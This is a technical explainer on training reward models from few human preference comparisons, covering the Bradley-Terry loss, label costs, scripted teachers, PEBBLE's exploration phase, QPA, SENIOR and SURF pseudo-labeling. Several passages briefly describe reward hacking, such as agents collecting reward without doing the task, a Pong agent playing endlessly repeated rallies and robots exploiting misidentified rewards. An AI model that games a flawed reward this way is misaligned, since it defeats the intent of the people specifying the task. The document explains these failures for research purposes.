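# Learning reward models from few human labels with pretraining and semi-supervised methods

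## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and why a few labels leave it undecided

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's behavior. Developers train it on human judgments of examples, then train the system to score higher. They use reward models for robots and language models, mostly on tasks where people can recognize a good result but can't easily define one. The human judgments are the expensive part, so researchers look for ways to use fewer of them.

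The further round of training is reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. An agent starts in some state (for a robot arm, a set of joint angles and speeds), takes an action and arrives in another state. At each step it receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions by a rule called its policy, and the learning algorithm keeps changing the policy to increase the total reward. For a language model, the policy is the rule for choosing the next word, and the reward usually comes once, for the whole answer. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. But nobody has a formula for how well an egg is scrambled, and when a formula is imperfect, agents often find ways to collect reward without doing the task.

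### The comparison loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with a network that learns from comparisons, and much later work builds on their loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program cuts short segments out of the recording.
2. A person watches two segments side by side and picks the better one, or calls them equal. This answer is a preference label. If the person cannot compare the two, the program drops the pair.
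3. The program fits the reward model to all the labels so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to raise the predicted reward. The new policy produces new behavior, which supplies new segments to compare.

These steps ran at the same time. The clips lasted one to two seconds. To choose which pairs to show, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different resamples of the labels, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed the person the pairs the models disagreed on most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

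The loop worked with little human input. On eight simulated robot tasks, the agent performed nearly as well with 700 labels as it did when it could see the true reward. With 900 labels, collected in under an hour, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behavior that had no existing reward formula.

### From a choice to a number

Fitting a reward to choices requires some assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $\hat r(s_t,a_t)$ for the predicted reward of a state and action, and $\hat R(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$ for the total over a segment $\sigma$. The predicted probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is

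$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

Only the gap between the totals matters. Elo ratings in chess work in the same way, with the difference in points predicting who wins.

Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labels:

$$\text{loss}=-\left[\,y\log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)+(1-y)\log\left(1-\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)\right)\right],$$

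where $y$ is 1 if the person preferred segment 1, 0 if the person preferred segment 2, and 0.5 for a tie.

If the reward model gives segment 1 a total of 5 and segment 2 a total of 3, the gap is 2 and the predicted probability that the person prefers segment 1 is $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx 0.88$. The loss is $-\log 0.88\approx 0.13$ if the person prefers segment 1 and $-\log 0.12\approx 2.13$, about seventeen times as much, if they prefer segment 2. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is equal in size to the error in the predicted probability, so a label that confirms the model's prediction changes little. Here the gradient has size 0.12 for a label favoring segment 1, which widens the gap, and 0.88 for a label favoring segment 2, which narrows it.

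People also make mistakes, and the formula treats a mistake on an obvious pair as nearly impossible. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. With this assumption, the 0.88 above becomes 0.84, no prediction can exceed 0.95, and even an absurd answer adds at most about 3 to the loss.

For language models, the same formula compares two answers to one prompt, using a single score for each answer instead of the sum over steps.

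Summing the rewards in a clip assumes that people give every moment equal weight, but they may judge mainly by one moment, such as when the robot drops the cup. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) lets the reward model learn a weight for each moment, and also lets each reward depend on what happened earlier in the clip. With labels from real people, its average score was 49 on mazes that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross, compared with 20 for a standard reward model and 59 for training on the task's own reward. On robot-arm tasks, the two reward models scored almost the same, at 75 and 73. Assuming equal weights can therefore lower scores considerably, but on some tasks it makes little difference.

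### What a label costs

Labels for one-second robot clips are cheap. Contractors answered in three to five seconds, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took roughly five hours of work. At the US minimum wage, that costs $36, or less than a cent per label.

Text takes longer to compare because someone has to read it. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took an average of 56 seconds for an everyday judgment of harmlessness and 57 for one of helpfulness. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models for language, reports between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at $0.10 to $0.70. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) found from their logs that a plain choice between two long answers that drew on a source document took 419 seconds on average.

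Expert judgment costs even more. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made 1,530 pairwise choices and 1,539 rubric scores in about 242 hours, time worth an estimated $48,500. Across both kinds of judgment, that averages just under five minutes and about $16 each. The licensed physicians in *ProMedical* (2026) spent around half an hour on each preference instance, including a detailed check against a rubric, and received $4 for it, so pay can be a poor guide to effort. Comparisons took longest in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test of professional work, where an expert needed more than an hour on average for one blinded comparison. OpenAI collected those comparisons to evaluate models, not to train a reward model, but a reward model for the same work would need the same kind of judgments.

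Some widely repeated figures have less evidence behind them. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, give 5 to 10 minutes and $10 to $30 per expert comparison, but they take these numbers from papers published in 2022 and 2023 and measured nothing themselves. The lawyers' figures do fall in or near that range. For ordinary crowdwork, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate $1.30 per human preference sample, calculated from what one 2022 data collection paid its crowdworkers. A sample that language models write and label costs them one to two cents, and this difference explains much of the interest in producing preference data without people.

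The labels are also uncertain, despite their cost. The GDPval experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The annotators in CH-Wang and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Even an error-free choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so 700 labels provide at most 700 bits for setting a network's many thousands of adjustable weights.

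### The scripted teacher

Because people are slow and expensive, researchers in robot control often replace them with a scripted teacher, a program that answers the comparisons from a known reward function. The experimenter takes a benchmark task that already has a reward, hides that reward from the agent, and has the program pick whichever segment has the higher total true reward. The answers are instant and free. Since the true reward is known, the experimenter can also measure exactly how well the trained agent does, which is impossible when the only standard is a person's judgment.

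Such a teacher never makes mistakes or gets tired, and it adds up rewards as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, includes less ideal teachers. One answers at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. A short-sighted one puts more weight on the end of the segment. Others skip a pair when neither segment is any good, or declare a tie when the totals are close. The learning methods tested did fairly well when the answers were correct, even with ties and skips, but often did poorly with the first two teachers, which could give wrong answers. People would therefore probably need to give more labels than a perfect scripted teacher.

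How much scripted labels overstate the usefulness of human labels depends on the task. In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, human labels ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful. The exception was a four-legged walker, where human labels worked better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. The human results were single runs, so these comparisons are rough.

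### Many rewards, the same labels

Some of the uncertainty that labels leave is harmless. Adding 10 to the reward of every step changes no prediction, because the two segments being compared have the same length and their totals rise equally. If all episodes are also equally long, the best policy stays the same too. More generally, ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in use (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*).

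With few labels that condition easily fails. Take a robot carrying a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person, a scene that Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use, with made-up numbers. Each clip gets two scores, one for how far the mug stays from the laptop and one for how far it stays from the person. The reward is a weighted sum of the two. Someone answers three questions:

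- They prefer a clip scoring (4, 3) to one scoring (1, 1).
- They prefer (3, 4) to (1, 1).
- They prefer (5, 5) to (3, 3).

Now the robot has to choose between two routes. Route A scores (6, 1), well clear of the laptop and close to the person. Route B scores (2, 6). Here are four reward functions that get all three answers right:

| Weight on laptop distance | Weight on person distance | Predicted gaps on the three labels | Reward of route A | Reward of route B | Route chosen |
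|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3, 2, 2 | 6 | 2 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 2, 3, 2 | 1 | 6 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 5, 5, 4 | 7 | 8 | B |
| 1 | −0.5 | 2, 0.5, 1 | 5.5 | −1 | A |

The first two rewards have exactly the same total loss, about 0.30, but lead the robot to take opposite routes. The last one rewards the robot for moving the hot coffee toward the person. Its loss is higher as written, but multiplying both its weights by ten brings the loss below 0.01, because the loss keeps falling as gaps with the right sign grow.

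The standard way to keep the weights from growing without limit is to penalize their size. With that penalty, the best fit here gives the two distances equal weight, and the robot takes route B. That may well be what the person wanted, but the equal weighting comes from the penalty, since the person never said whether the two distances matter equally.

One more label, comparing route A with route B, would settle the choice between them. Merker and colleagues have the robot look for such questions. A person first demonstrates the task while paying little attention to one feature, such as the distance to people. The robot works out which features the demonstrations covered well and starts from a prior that is narrow for those, flat for the neglected ones and close to zero for irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple on the table. A language model estimates which features are irrelevant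 from the task description. In simulation, questions chosen using this prior beat those chosen the standard way by up to 30.8% when there were few questions.

A neural reward model isn't limited to a short list of named features, so it can be wrong in many more ways. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong when they collected all their labels at the start of training. The learned reward captured only part of the game. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

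More labels of the same kind may not help. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 scripted comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. The models predicted 93% to 98% of held-out comparisons correctly. Policies trained on them succeeded 10% of the time at reaching a target, 60% at feeding a patient and 1% at scratching an itch, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for policies trained on the true reward. In nearly all the training clips for the feeding task, the spoon came from in front of the face, so "move further in this direction" predicted the answers about as well as "get closer to the mouth". The trained robot carried the spoon toward the head and even behind it. The learned rewards also scored these bad policies above the good ones, which rules out a failure of the reinforcement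 learning step. The labeled clips covered too few situations, as a small set of labels usually will.

According to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), unlimited labels on every possible comparison would determine the best policy if people see everything that happens and choose with exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities. This works because the choices are noisy: how often people prefer one option to another reveals the size of the gap in reward, whereas perfectly consistent answers reveal only the order. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) constructs cases where two rewards agree on every noiseless segment comparison but differ on the best action. For example, suppose a safe action has a reward of 1, and a risky one has a reward of 3 or 0 with equal chance, for an average of 1.5. Lowering the 3 to 1.5 keeps the three outcomes in the same order, but the risky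 action's average drops to 0.75, so the safe action becomes better. Telling these two cases apart requires knowing how often people choose each option, and a few hundred labels spread over a few hundred different pairs provide little information about that.

When several reward functions fit the labels equally well, the reward model's random starting weights can affect which one it learns. In *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, Verma and Kambhampati (2023) had an agent learn to reach one corner of a small grid, with a scripted teacher comparing its paths. Before any labels, the random weights gave some squares higher rewards than others. The agent did significantly better when this pattern happened to point toward the goal than when it pointed elsewhere. Verma and Kambhampati propose training the model to give every visited square the same reward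 before the teacher compares any paths. They averaged only three runs, on two toy grids, so the size of the effect in other tasks is unknown.

Information beyond the human labels can come from several sources. People can only judge the behavior they are shown, so *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) has the agent explore for novelty before the first question. A model can label more pairs itself, and its guesses are then used as training data. Adding altered copies of a labeled pair builds in the designer's assumption that the person would have given the same answer for each copy. The reward model's features, which can be learned from unlabeled behavior, determine which situations get similar rewards. The reward model can also start from the weights of a pretrained language model instead of random ones, in which case it starts with the biases that model learned in training.

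## Exploring before the first question is asked

At the start of training the policy is random, so the first clips a person sees show a robot flailing. If a four-legged robot lies on its back and twitches in both clips, someone who wants it to walk has almost no reason to prefer either. If the person answers with Bradley-Terry probabilities and the clips' true total rewards differ by 0.1, they pick the better clip 52.5% of the time, and one answer gives about 0.002 bits of information about which clip is better. If the totals differ by 2, as in the earlier example, an answer gives 0.47 bits, more than 250 times as much.

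A scripted teacher gets even the tiny difference right, but the reward model still learns only about twitching. It has no examples of the robot standing up, so its scores for standing are arbitrary. The agent then trains on those scores and can use up many labels before the clips improve. Human demonstrations would help, but they are hard to obtain. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues instead have the agent explore by itself first.

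### How PEBBLE works

During the exploration phase the agent receives no labels and no reward from the task. It gets a reward for novelty instead, which researchers call an intrinsic reward. The formal goal is to maximize the entropy of the states it visits,

$$\mathcal{H}(s)=-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p(s)}[\log p(s)],$$

where $p(s)$ is the density of the agent's visits around state $s$. Entropy is low when the agent keeps returning to the same few states. It is highest when the visits "cover the entire state space equally well", as *SEMDICE* (2025), a later method with the same objective, puts it.

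Nobody can calculate $p(s)$ directly for a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds, so PEBBLE estimates it from distances. Take one of $N$ stored states and grow a ball around it until the ball reaches the $k$-th nearest other state. The density there is roughly $k$ divided by $N$ times the ball's volume. In $q$ dimensions the volume is proportional to the radius to the power $q$, so $-\log p(s)$ is $q$ times the logarithm of the radius, plus a constant. Dropping the constants leaves the intrinsic reward

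$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t)=\log\lVert s_t-s_t^k\rVert,$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbor of $s_t$ in the replay buffer, the store of the agent's past transitions. When the agent lingers in one region, the buffer fills up with similar states, the distances shrink and the reward falls, so the agent does better by moving on. The program also divides the reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation, which keeps its size steady.

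Exploration lasts 10,000 steps, about ten episodes on the locomotion tasks. The questions then begin, using clips from the buffer. The reward model is still untrained, so it can't help choose good pairs. PEBBLE's code picks the first pairs at random, according to Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, so variety in the buffer is especially important for the first questions. For later questions, PEBBLE draws a large batch of pairs and keeps those for which the reward model's predicted probability is closest to one half. On the locomotion tasks, the teacher answered a new set of questions every 20,000 steps.

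Between sets of questions, the agent trains on transitions from the whole buffer. Reusing old experience greatly reduces how much practice the agent needs, but the buffer stores each transition with the reward predicted at the time, which can become outdated. Suppose the first reward model gave a forward lunge 0.2, and after 140 more labels the new model gives it −0.4. If the old reward stays in the buffer, the agent keeps learning that lunging is good. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by using algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, but these need far more of it. PEBBLE instead recalculates every stored reward whenever the reward model changes, a step called relabeling. After exploration, relabeling replaces the novelty rewards with predictions of the task reward, so the agent can also learn the task from what it did while exploring.

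### How much exploration helped

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with a scripted teacher on three simulated locomotion tasks (a running cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot called Quadruped), with ten runs each. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE did as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. Preference PPO, their reimplementation of Christiano and colleagues' method, received up to 2,100 labels but did worse than PPO trained on the true reward.

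That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration, because PEBBLE also uses a different learning algorithm, relabels its buffer and selects its questions differently. An ablation on Quadruped with 1,400 labels separates some of these effects. Relabeling improved performance significantly, and adding exploration made learning faster and raised the final score. Lee and colleagues also added the exploration phase to Preference PPO, which then did better on Quadruped and the walker. Exploration therefore seems to help with either algorithm, though the ablation covers only one task.

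On six robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE again matched training on the true reward, but it needed many more labels. The budgets started at 2,500 labels and reached 50,000 for opening a drawer or sweeping an object into place. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, 50,000 labels would take a person 40 to 70 hours.

Lee and colleagues also acted as the teachers, watching one-second clips for at most an hour per behavior. They used 50 queries to teach a cart to swing a pole, 50 to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip, and 200 to teach Quadruped to wave a front leg. The walker had earned the maximum score on the benchmark's own reward while walking on one leg, and another 200 queries taught it to use both.

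Christiano and colleagues had needed 900 labels for the backflip, 18 times as many. Exploration can't be credited with the whole difference, because the learning algorithm had also changed, and the people giving the labels had designed the method and knew what it needed. No trial with human labelers left out the exploration phase, and the evidence of success is video rather than scores.

### How units decide what counts as new

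The exploration phase involves no human judgments, but it does depend on a choice by the designers. The intrinsic reward uses the distance between two states, and a robot's state mixes quantities of different kinds. Suppose state A differs from its neighbor only in position, by 0.5 meters, and state B differs from its neighbor only in a joint angle, by 1 radian. Here are their rewards when the designers record position in meters and in decimeters:

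| | Position in meters | Position in decimeters |
|---|---|---|
| State A, moved | log 0.5 = −0.69 | log 5 = 1.61 |
| State B, turned | log 1 = 0 | log 1 = 0 |
| More novel | B | A |

When distance is measured in meters, the agent earns more reward by bending its joints, and the buffer fills with strange poses. When it is measured in decimeters, the agent earns more by traveling. Someone who wants the robot to walk gets more useful clips with decimeters, while someone who wants it to wave gets more useful clips with meters, though neither of them chose the units. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation doesn't help, because it scales the rewards for bending and traveling by the same factor and doesn't change which is larger.

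The exact entropy would not have this problem, because changing the units of one coordinate adds the same constant to the entropy of every policy, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The dependence on units comes from the nearest-neighbor estimate and would disappear only with a very large number of samples. 10,000 steps are very few for Quadruped's 58-dimensional state. In *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (2024), Bai, Zhao and colleagues keep PEBBLE's exploration in their method and point out that the buffer covers only a tiny part of the possible states and actions.

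Designers could rescale every coordinate to the same spread. That removes the units, but designers would still be assuming that a typical change in one coordinate is as interesting as a typical change in any other.

### A bound on the number of labels

PEBBLE has no guarantee about how many labels are enough. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove such a guarantee for a simpler setting in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, REGIME, collects all the behavior before anyone answers a question, so the person can label every pair in one go without waiting for the robot.

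The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features that the designer already knows, and that people choose with exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities. It also assumes that the agent can learn an accurate model of what its actions do, without any reward. REGIME uses that model to predict the average features $\hat\phi(\pi)$ of each policy $\pi$. It then repeatedly picks the two policies that maximize

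$$\lVert\hat\phi(\pi^0)-\hat\phi(\pi^1)\rVert_{\hat\Sigma^{-1}},$$

where the matrix $\hat\Sigma$ records the feature differences between the pairs chosen so far. A difference counts for more if it points in a direction that earlier pairs have barely covered.

In the example of the robot with the coffee mug, the better clip in all three labeled pairs kept the mug farther from both the laptop and the person. REGIME would next select a pair in which one distance rises while the other falls, such as routes A and B. Because the formula measures each difference against those already covered, changing a feature's units affects the result only through a regularization term.

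Leaving out the length of the task and some limits on sizes, the number of labels REGIME needs is

$$N_{\text{labels}}=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\kappa^2d^2}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

$\epsilon$ is how far the final policy may fall short of the best one. $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms, so the bound describes how the number of labels grows but can't be used to calculate how many are needed. Halving $\epsilon$ or doubling the number of features quadruples the labels. The number of possible states doesn't appear in the bound. In an earlier algorithm, each new pair of trajectories needed its own label, so the labels also grew with the square of the number of states. The number of trajectories REGIME collects still grows this way when the environment has no simplifying structure, but people don't have to judge them all.

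The number of human labels needed is independent of the number of states only because the designer supplies known features. Without them, each combination of state and action needs its own weight, so $d$ is the number of such combinations and the number of labels grows with $d^2$.

The factor $\kappa$ is the largest value of one over the slope of the logistic curve, and it grows exponentially with the highest total reward a trajectory can earn. Raising that maximum from 5 to 10 increases $\kappa$ from about 150 to about 22,000 and multiplies the bound by more than 20,000. When one trajectory is far better than the other, the curve is nearly flat and the answers are too consistent to reveal the size of the gap. The bound covers the worst case, and real tasks may need far fewer labels.

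Zhan and colleagues reduce the problem by having people compare two actions in the same situation instead of two whole trajectories. The exponential then depends only on how much a single action can matter, which is usually less than how much a whole trajectory can. But people have to judge each action by how things would turn out if the agent behaved perfectly from then on, which may be hard.

In later theoretical work, the agent explores at random, which keeps the computation manageable. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour's *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds optimal experimental design, a statistical method for choosing informative measurements, to select whole batches of comparisons.

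### Labels for behavior the agent has abandoned

Broad exploration makes sense early on, when almost any behavior might be what the person wants, but it can waste questions later. A walker that has learned to stay upright gains little from a comparison of two ways of lying on the floor, yet clips of both remain in the buffer. Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment, meaning the questions are about behavior the current policy no longer produces.

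Their simplest demonstration is a point that has to cross a square to reach a goal, with a budget of eight labels. They ran PEBBLE with random pairs and with pairs on which several reward models disagreed. Both methods mostly selected clips from outside the areas the current policy visited. When they drew pairs only from recent behavior, the point learned to reach the goal much better. This could explain why Lee and colleagues had earlier found that picking pairs by uncertainty beat random picking on Quadruped but brought no gain on the walker or the cheetah, since a pair can be very informative about the reward in general without helping the agent make its next improvement.

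Hu and colleagues' method, QPA, draws its questions only from the agent's most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. It also draws half of the agent's training data from those trajectories and cuts each labeled pair into several shorter ones. With 100 scripted labels on the walking task, QPA scored 803 on average over five runs. PEBBLE scored 389, and SURF, which adds labels predicted by the reward model, scored 611. Training on the true reward scored 949. Changing only the source of the questions also improved PEBBLE considerably on three locomotion tasks, so QPA's other changes don't explain the whole gain. Taking 20% or 50% of the questions from the full buffer made QPA worse. QPA also beat PEBBLE on the cheetah task with 100 labels from two people.

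The exploration phase still has a purpose. Hu and colleagues keep it as an optional first step, and their settings give it 9,000 steps, or about nine episodes. If the first ten of the 100 walking labels come right after it, those ten questions are about exploratory behavior, the most recent available. By the next set, 20,000 steps later, the last ten episodes contain none of it, so QPA in effect limits how long exploration can influence the questions.

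Hu and colleagues support the idea with an error bound. Let $\epsilon$ now stand for the average error of the learned reward over the states and actions that the current policy $\pi$ produces, and let $\alpha$ be the error in estimating long-run totals from that learned reward. Then the average error in the policy's estimated value is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to future rewards. With the usual $\gamma=0.99$, reward errors count a hundredfold, but errors in places the policy never goes don't count at all. The weakness of this argument is that it concerns only the policy the agent already has. To improve, the agent must compare what it does with things it doesn't do yet, and there the bound promises nothing. QPA relies on the randomness in its learning algorithm to try nearby alternatives, and when Hu and colleagues removed the part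 of the algorithm that encourages this randomness, performance suffered.

Recent behavior isn't always the best source of questions. On robot-arm tasks, QPA's lead in Hu and colleagues' own tests was small compared with the variation between runs. For example, it opened a door 84% of the time, compared with 80% for PEBBLE, whose standard deviation was 40 points. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, tested both methods on six such tasks, with 250 to 1,000 scripted labels and five runs each. They also added their own changes to PEBBLE. These were the success rates at the end of training:

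| Task | PEBBLE | QPA | PEBBLE with SENIOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door lock | 82% | 90% | 92% |
| Window close | 60% | 26% | 98% |
| Handle press | 42% | 80% | 94% |
| Window open | 20% | 36% | 68% |
| Door open | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Door unlock | 52% | 28% | 84% |
| Average | 53% | 53% | 86% |

QPA did far better than PEBBLE at pressing a handle and far worse at closing a window, and the two were equal on average. One possible reason is that the clips in a small, recent set can be too similar. Hu and colleagues mention this risk, and they used larger buffers for the robot arm.

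### Exploration that continues after the first labels

SENIOR keeps PEBBLE's exploration phase, but once labels arrive, it gives the agent a bonus for moving its gripper to positions that are common in the preference data and rare in the agent's recent experience. The bonus fades as training goes on. To form questions, SENIOR picks clips in which the gripper moves a lot and pairs those that move in different directions. These clips are easier for a person to tell apart, though the scripted teacher in the simulations didn't need that help. With a different base algorithm, SENIOR reached 97% on the same six tasks. On a physical arm, that version opened a door in 85% of 20 attempts, compared with 50% for PEBBLE.

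These gains also depend on assumptions about the task. The designers now measure novelty only by the gripper's position, which avoids having to weigh meters against radians but assumes that nothing else counts. Favoring clips with a lot of motion suits tasks with doors and windows, but would probably work much less well for a task such as holding a cup still.

*S-EPOA* (2024) also aims for clips that people can tell apart, but it changes the exploration phase. Visiting many states doesn't guarantee that any two clips look different, because a single clip may include all of them. S-EPOA therefore replaces the entropy reward with skill discovery, in which the agent learns a set of distinct behaviors, each with its own code. The program can then show the person two different behaviors to compare, starting with the first question.

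The agent can also explore where the reward model is uncertain. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced RUNE, which trains several reward models and gives the agent a bonus where they disagree. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) combines a similar bonus with PEBBLE's exploration phase to teach a drone stunts. A third of the questions pair a new flight with an older one, which serves as a reference for judging progress. On a simulated walking task, adding the bonus raised the best score from 778 to 829, but this gain could be due to chance because there were only three runs, with standard deviations above 50. The full method, which also changes how the reward model handles uncertainty, reached 88% of the performance of a hand-written reward on the drone, compared with 55% for ordinary Preference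 PPO.

PEBBLE's original recipe is still in use in 2026. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns a separate reward model for each of several objectives, starts with the same logarithmic distance reward. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), where a vision-language model supplies the feedback, also uses this reward in its entropy-based warm-up. The paper mentions that the agent, with no feedback yet, may do undesirable things while exploring. This is harmless in a simulator, but a physical robot could damage itself or its surroundings.

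*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has no separate exploration phase. Its agent learns a model of how its actions change the world and uses it to imagine possible trajectories. It scores each one by predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the effects of actions and the long-run value. It then carries out the first action of the best plan and plans again. The agent therefore explores from the beginning, but mainly where it also expects high reward. When choosing clips to ask the teacher about, it also favors those with high predicted reward and high uncertainty. On ten robot-arm tasks with a scripted teacher, success averaged over all of training was 76%, compared with 61% for RUNE and 63% for the same planner without the bonuses or this way of choosing questions.

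Removing only the bonus for uncertainty about the reward hardly changed the average, which was 75.5%. Removing only the bonus for uncertainty about what actions do lowered it to about 70%, and choosing the questions by a standard method instead lowered it to 69%. On these tasks, learning what actions do, which requires no human labels, mattered more than seeking out states where the reward was uncertain. Nabail and colleagues did not compare their method with PEBBLE, so their results don't show whether planning from the start beats exploring first.

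## Letting the reward model label robot behavior itself

After 500,000 steps of practice, a simulated robot's replay buffer contains 10,000 separate clips of 50 steps, which can form about 50 million pairs. A person might judge 100 of those pairs. The reward model can predict an answer for each of the others with very little compute, and *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) trains it on some of these predictions as though a person had given them. A prediction used this way is called a pseudo-label.

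Pseudo-labels were already common in image recognition, and researchers had combined a few human annotations with unlabeled recordings to learn rewards for robot arms. SURF applied pseudo-labels to comparisons between clips.

### From predictions to training data

SURF keeps most of PEBBLE, including the exploration phase, and changes how the reward model trains:

1. After each set of human labels, the program draws unlabeled pairs from the buffer at random. It draws 100 times as many as the person has just labeled if the total budget is under 1,000 labels, and 10 times as many otherwise.
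2. The reward model predicts the preference for each pair, and the more probable answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The program ignores the pair unless the probability of that answer exceeds a confidence threshold $\tau$.
4. The reward model trains on the human labels and the remaining pseudo-labels together.

The program repeats the prediction at every training step, so a pseudo-label can disappear or flip when the reward model changes. SURF also trains on randomly cropped clips, a form of data augmentation.

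Write $\ell(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)$ for the usual cross-entropy loss on one pair. With subscript $l$ for a labeled pair and $u$ for an unlabeled one, the combined loss is the average of

$$\ell(\sigma_l^1,\sigma_l^2,y)+\lambda\cdot\mathbb{1}[\hat p_u>\tau]\cdot\ell(\sigma_u^1,\sigma_u^2,\hat y),$$

where $\hat y$ is the pseudo-label and $\hat p_u$ is its predicted probability. The bracketed term is 1 if the probability exceeds the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much pseudo-labels count compared with human ones.

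Park and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and put four unlabeled pairs in each training batch for every labeled pair, because many unlabeled pairs fall below the threshold. The threshold was 0.99 on most tasks and 0.999 on three.

### What the threshold measures

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a threshold of $\tau$ requires a gap between the two predicted totals of at least $\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$:

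| Threshold | Smallest gap in total reward | Average gap per step over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.14 |

A 99% threshold sounds strict, but SURF's reward model can give each step anything from −1 to 1, so two clips can differ by up to 100 in total. A gap of 4.6 is less than 5% of that range. (SURF uses the plain formula here. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random would cap every prediction at 0.95, and no pair would ever pass.)

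A label can pass the threshold and still be wrong, because the threshold applies only to the size of the predicted gap. In the example of the robot with the coffee mug, four reward functions fitted all three of the person's answers but gave conflicting predictions about the routes. If all their weights are multiplied by ten, they still fit the answers, but each now labels the pair of routes with more than 99.9% confidence, two in favor of route A and two in favor of route B.

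Ordinary training inflates rewards this way because larger rewards lower the loss on every correctly predicted label. More and more unlabeled pairs then pass the threshold, even though the person hasn't answered any new questions.

If the reward model were well calibrated, the person would agree with 99 out of 100 labels that it predicted with 99% confidence. Checking that would take several hundred labels that the model hadn't trained on, which is more than many of these experiments use in total.

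### Why a model can learn from its own answers

A pseudo-label contains no new information about the person, but the unlabeled clips show what kinds of behavior occur and how they vary. *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) describes how a model can learn from unlabeled examples by fitting the labels it has while minimizing the entropy of its predictions on the unlabeled examples. The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction is 1 bit at 50% and falls to 0 as the prediction approaches certainty. The paper shows that self-training, in which a model repeatedly trains on its own confident labels, is a special case.

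The same weights score every clip, so a reward model can't make each prediction confident separately. It has to find a reward function that makes many of them confident at once. In the coffee example, caring only about the laptop and caring only about the person fit the three answers equally well. Suppose the clips in the buffer typically differ by 6 in their distance from the laptop but by only 1 in their distance from the person:

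- With a weight of 1 on the laptop and 0 on the person, a typical gap is 6, and the prediction has an entropy of 0.025 bits.
- With a weight of 0 on the laptop and 1 on the person, a typical gap is 1, and the entropy is 0.84 bits.

Entropy minimization therefore favors the first reward function and, in general, rewards that depend on whatever varies most in the buffer. On many robot tasks, it is reasonable to guess that people care about what varies most. For example, a walker that falls differs in many ways from one that keeps going, and people care about the difference. In the coffee example, the guess is bad if the person is worried about being burned.

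The usual justification for reducing entropy in classification is that the boundary between classes runs through a region with few examples. Photographs of cats and dogs, for instance, form two clusters with few pictures in between. If a model's boundary runs through the middle of a cluster, many of its predictions are uncertain, and reducing their entropy moves the boundary to the gap between clusters.

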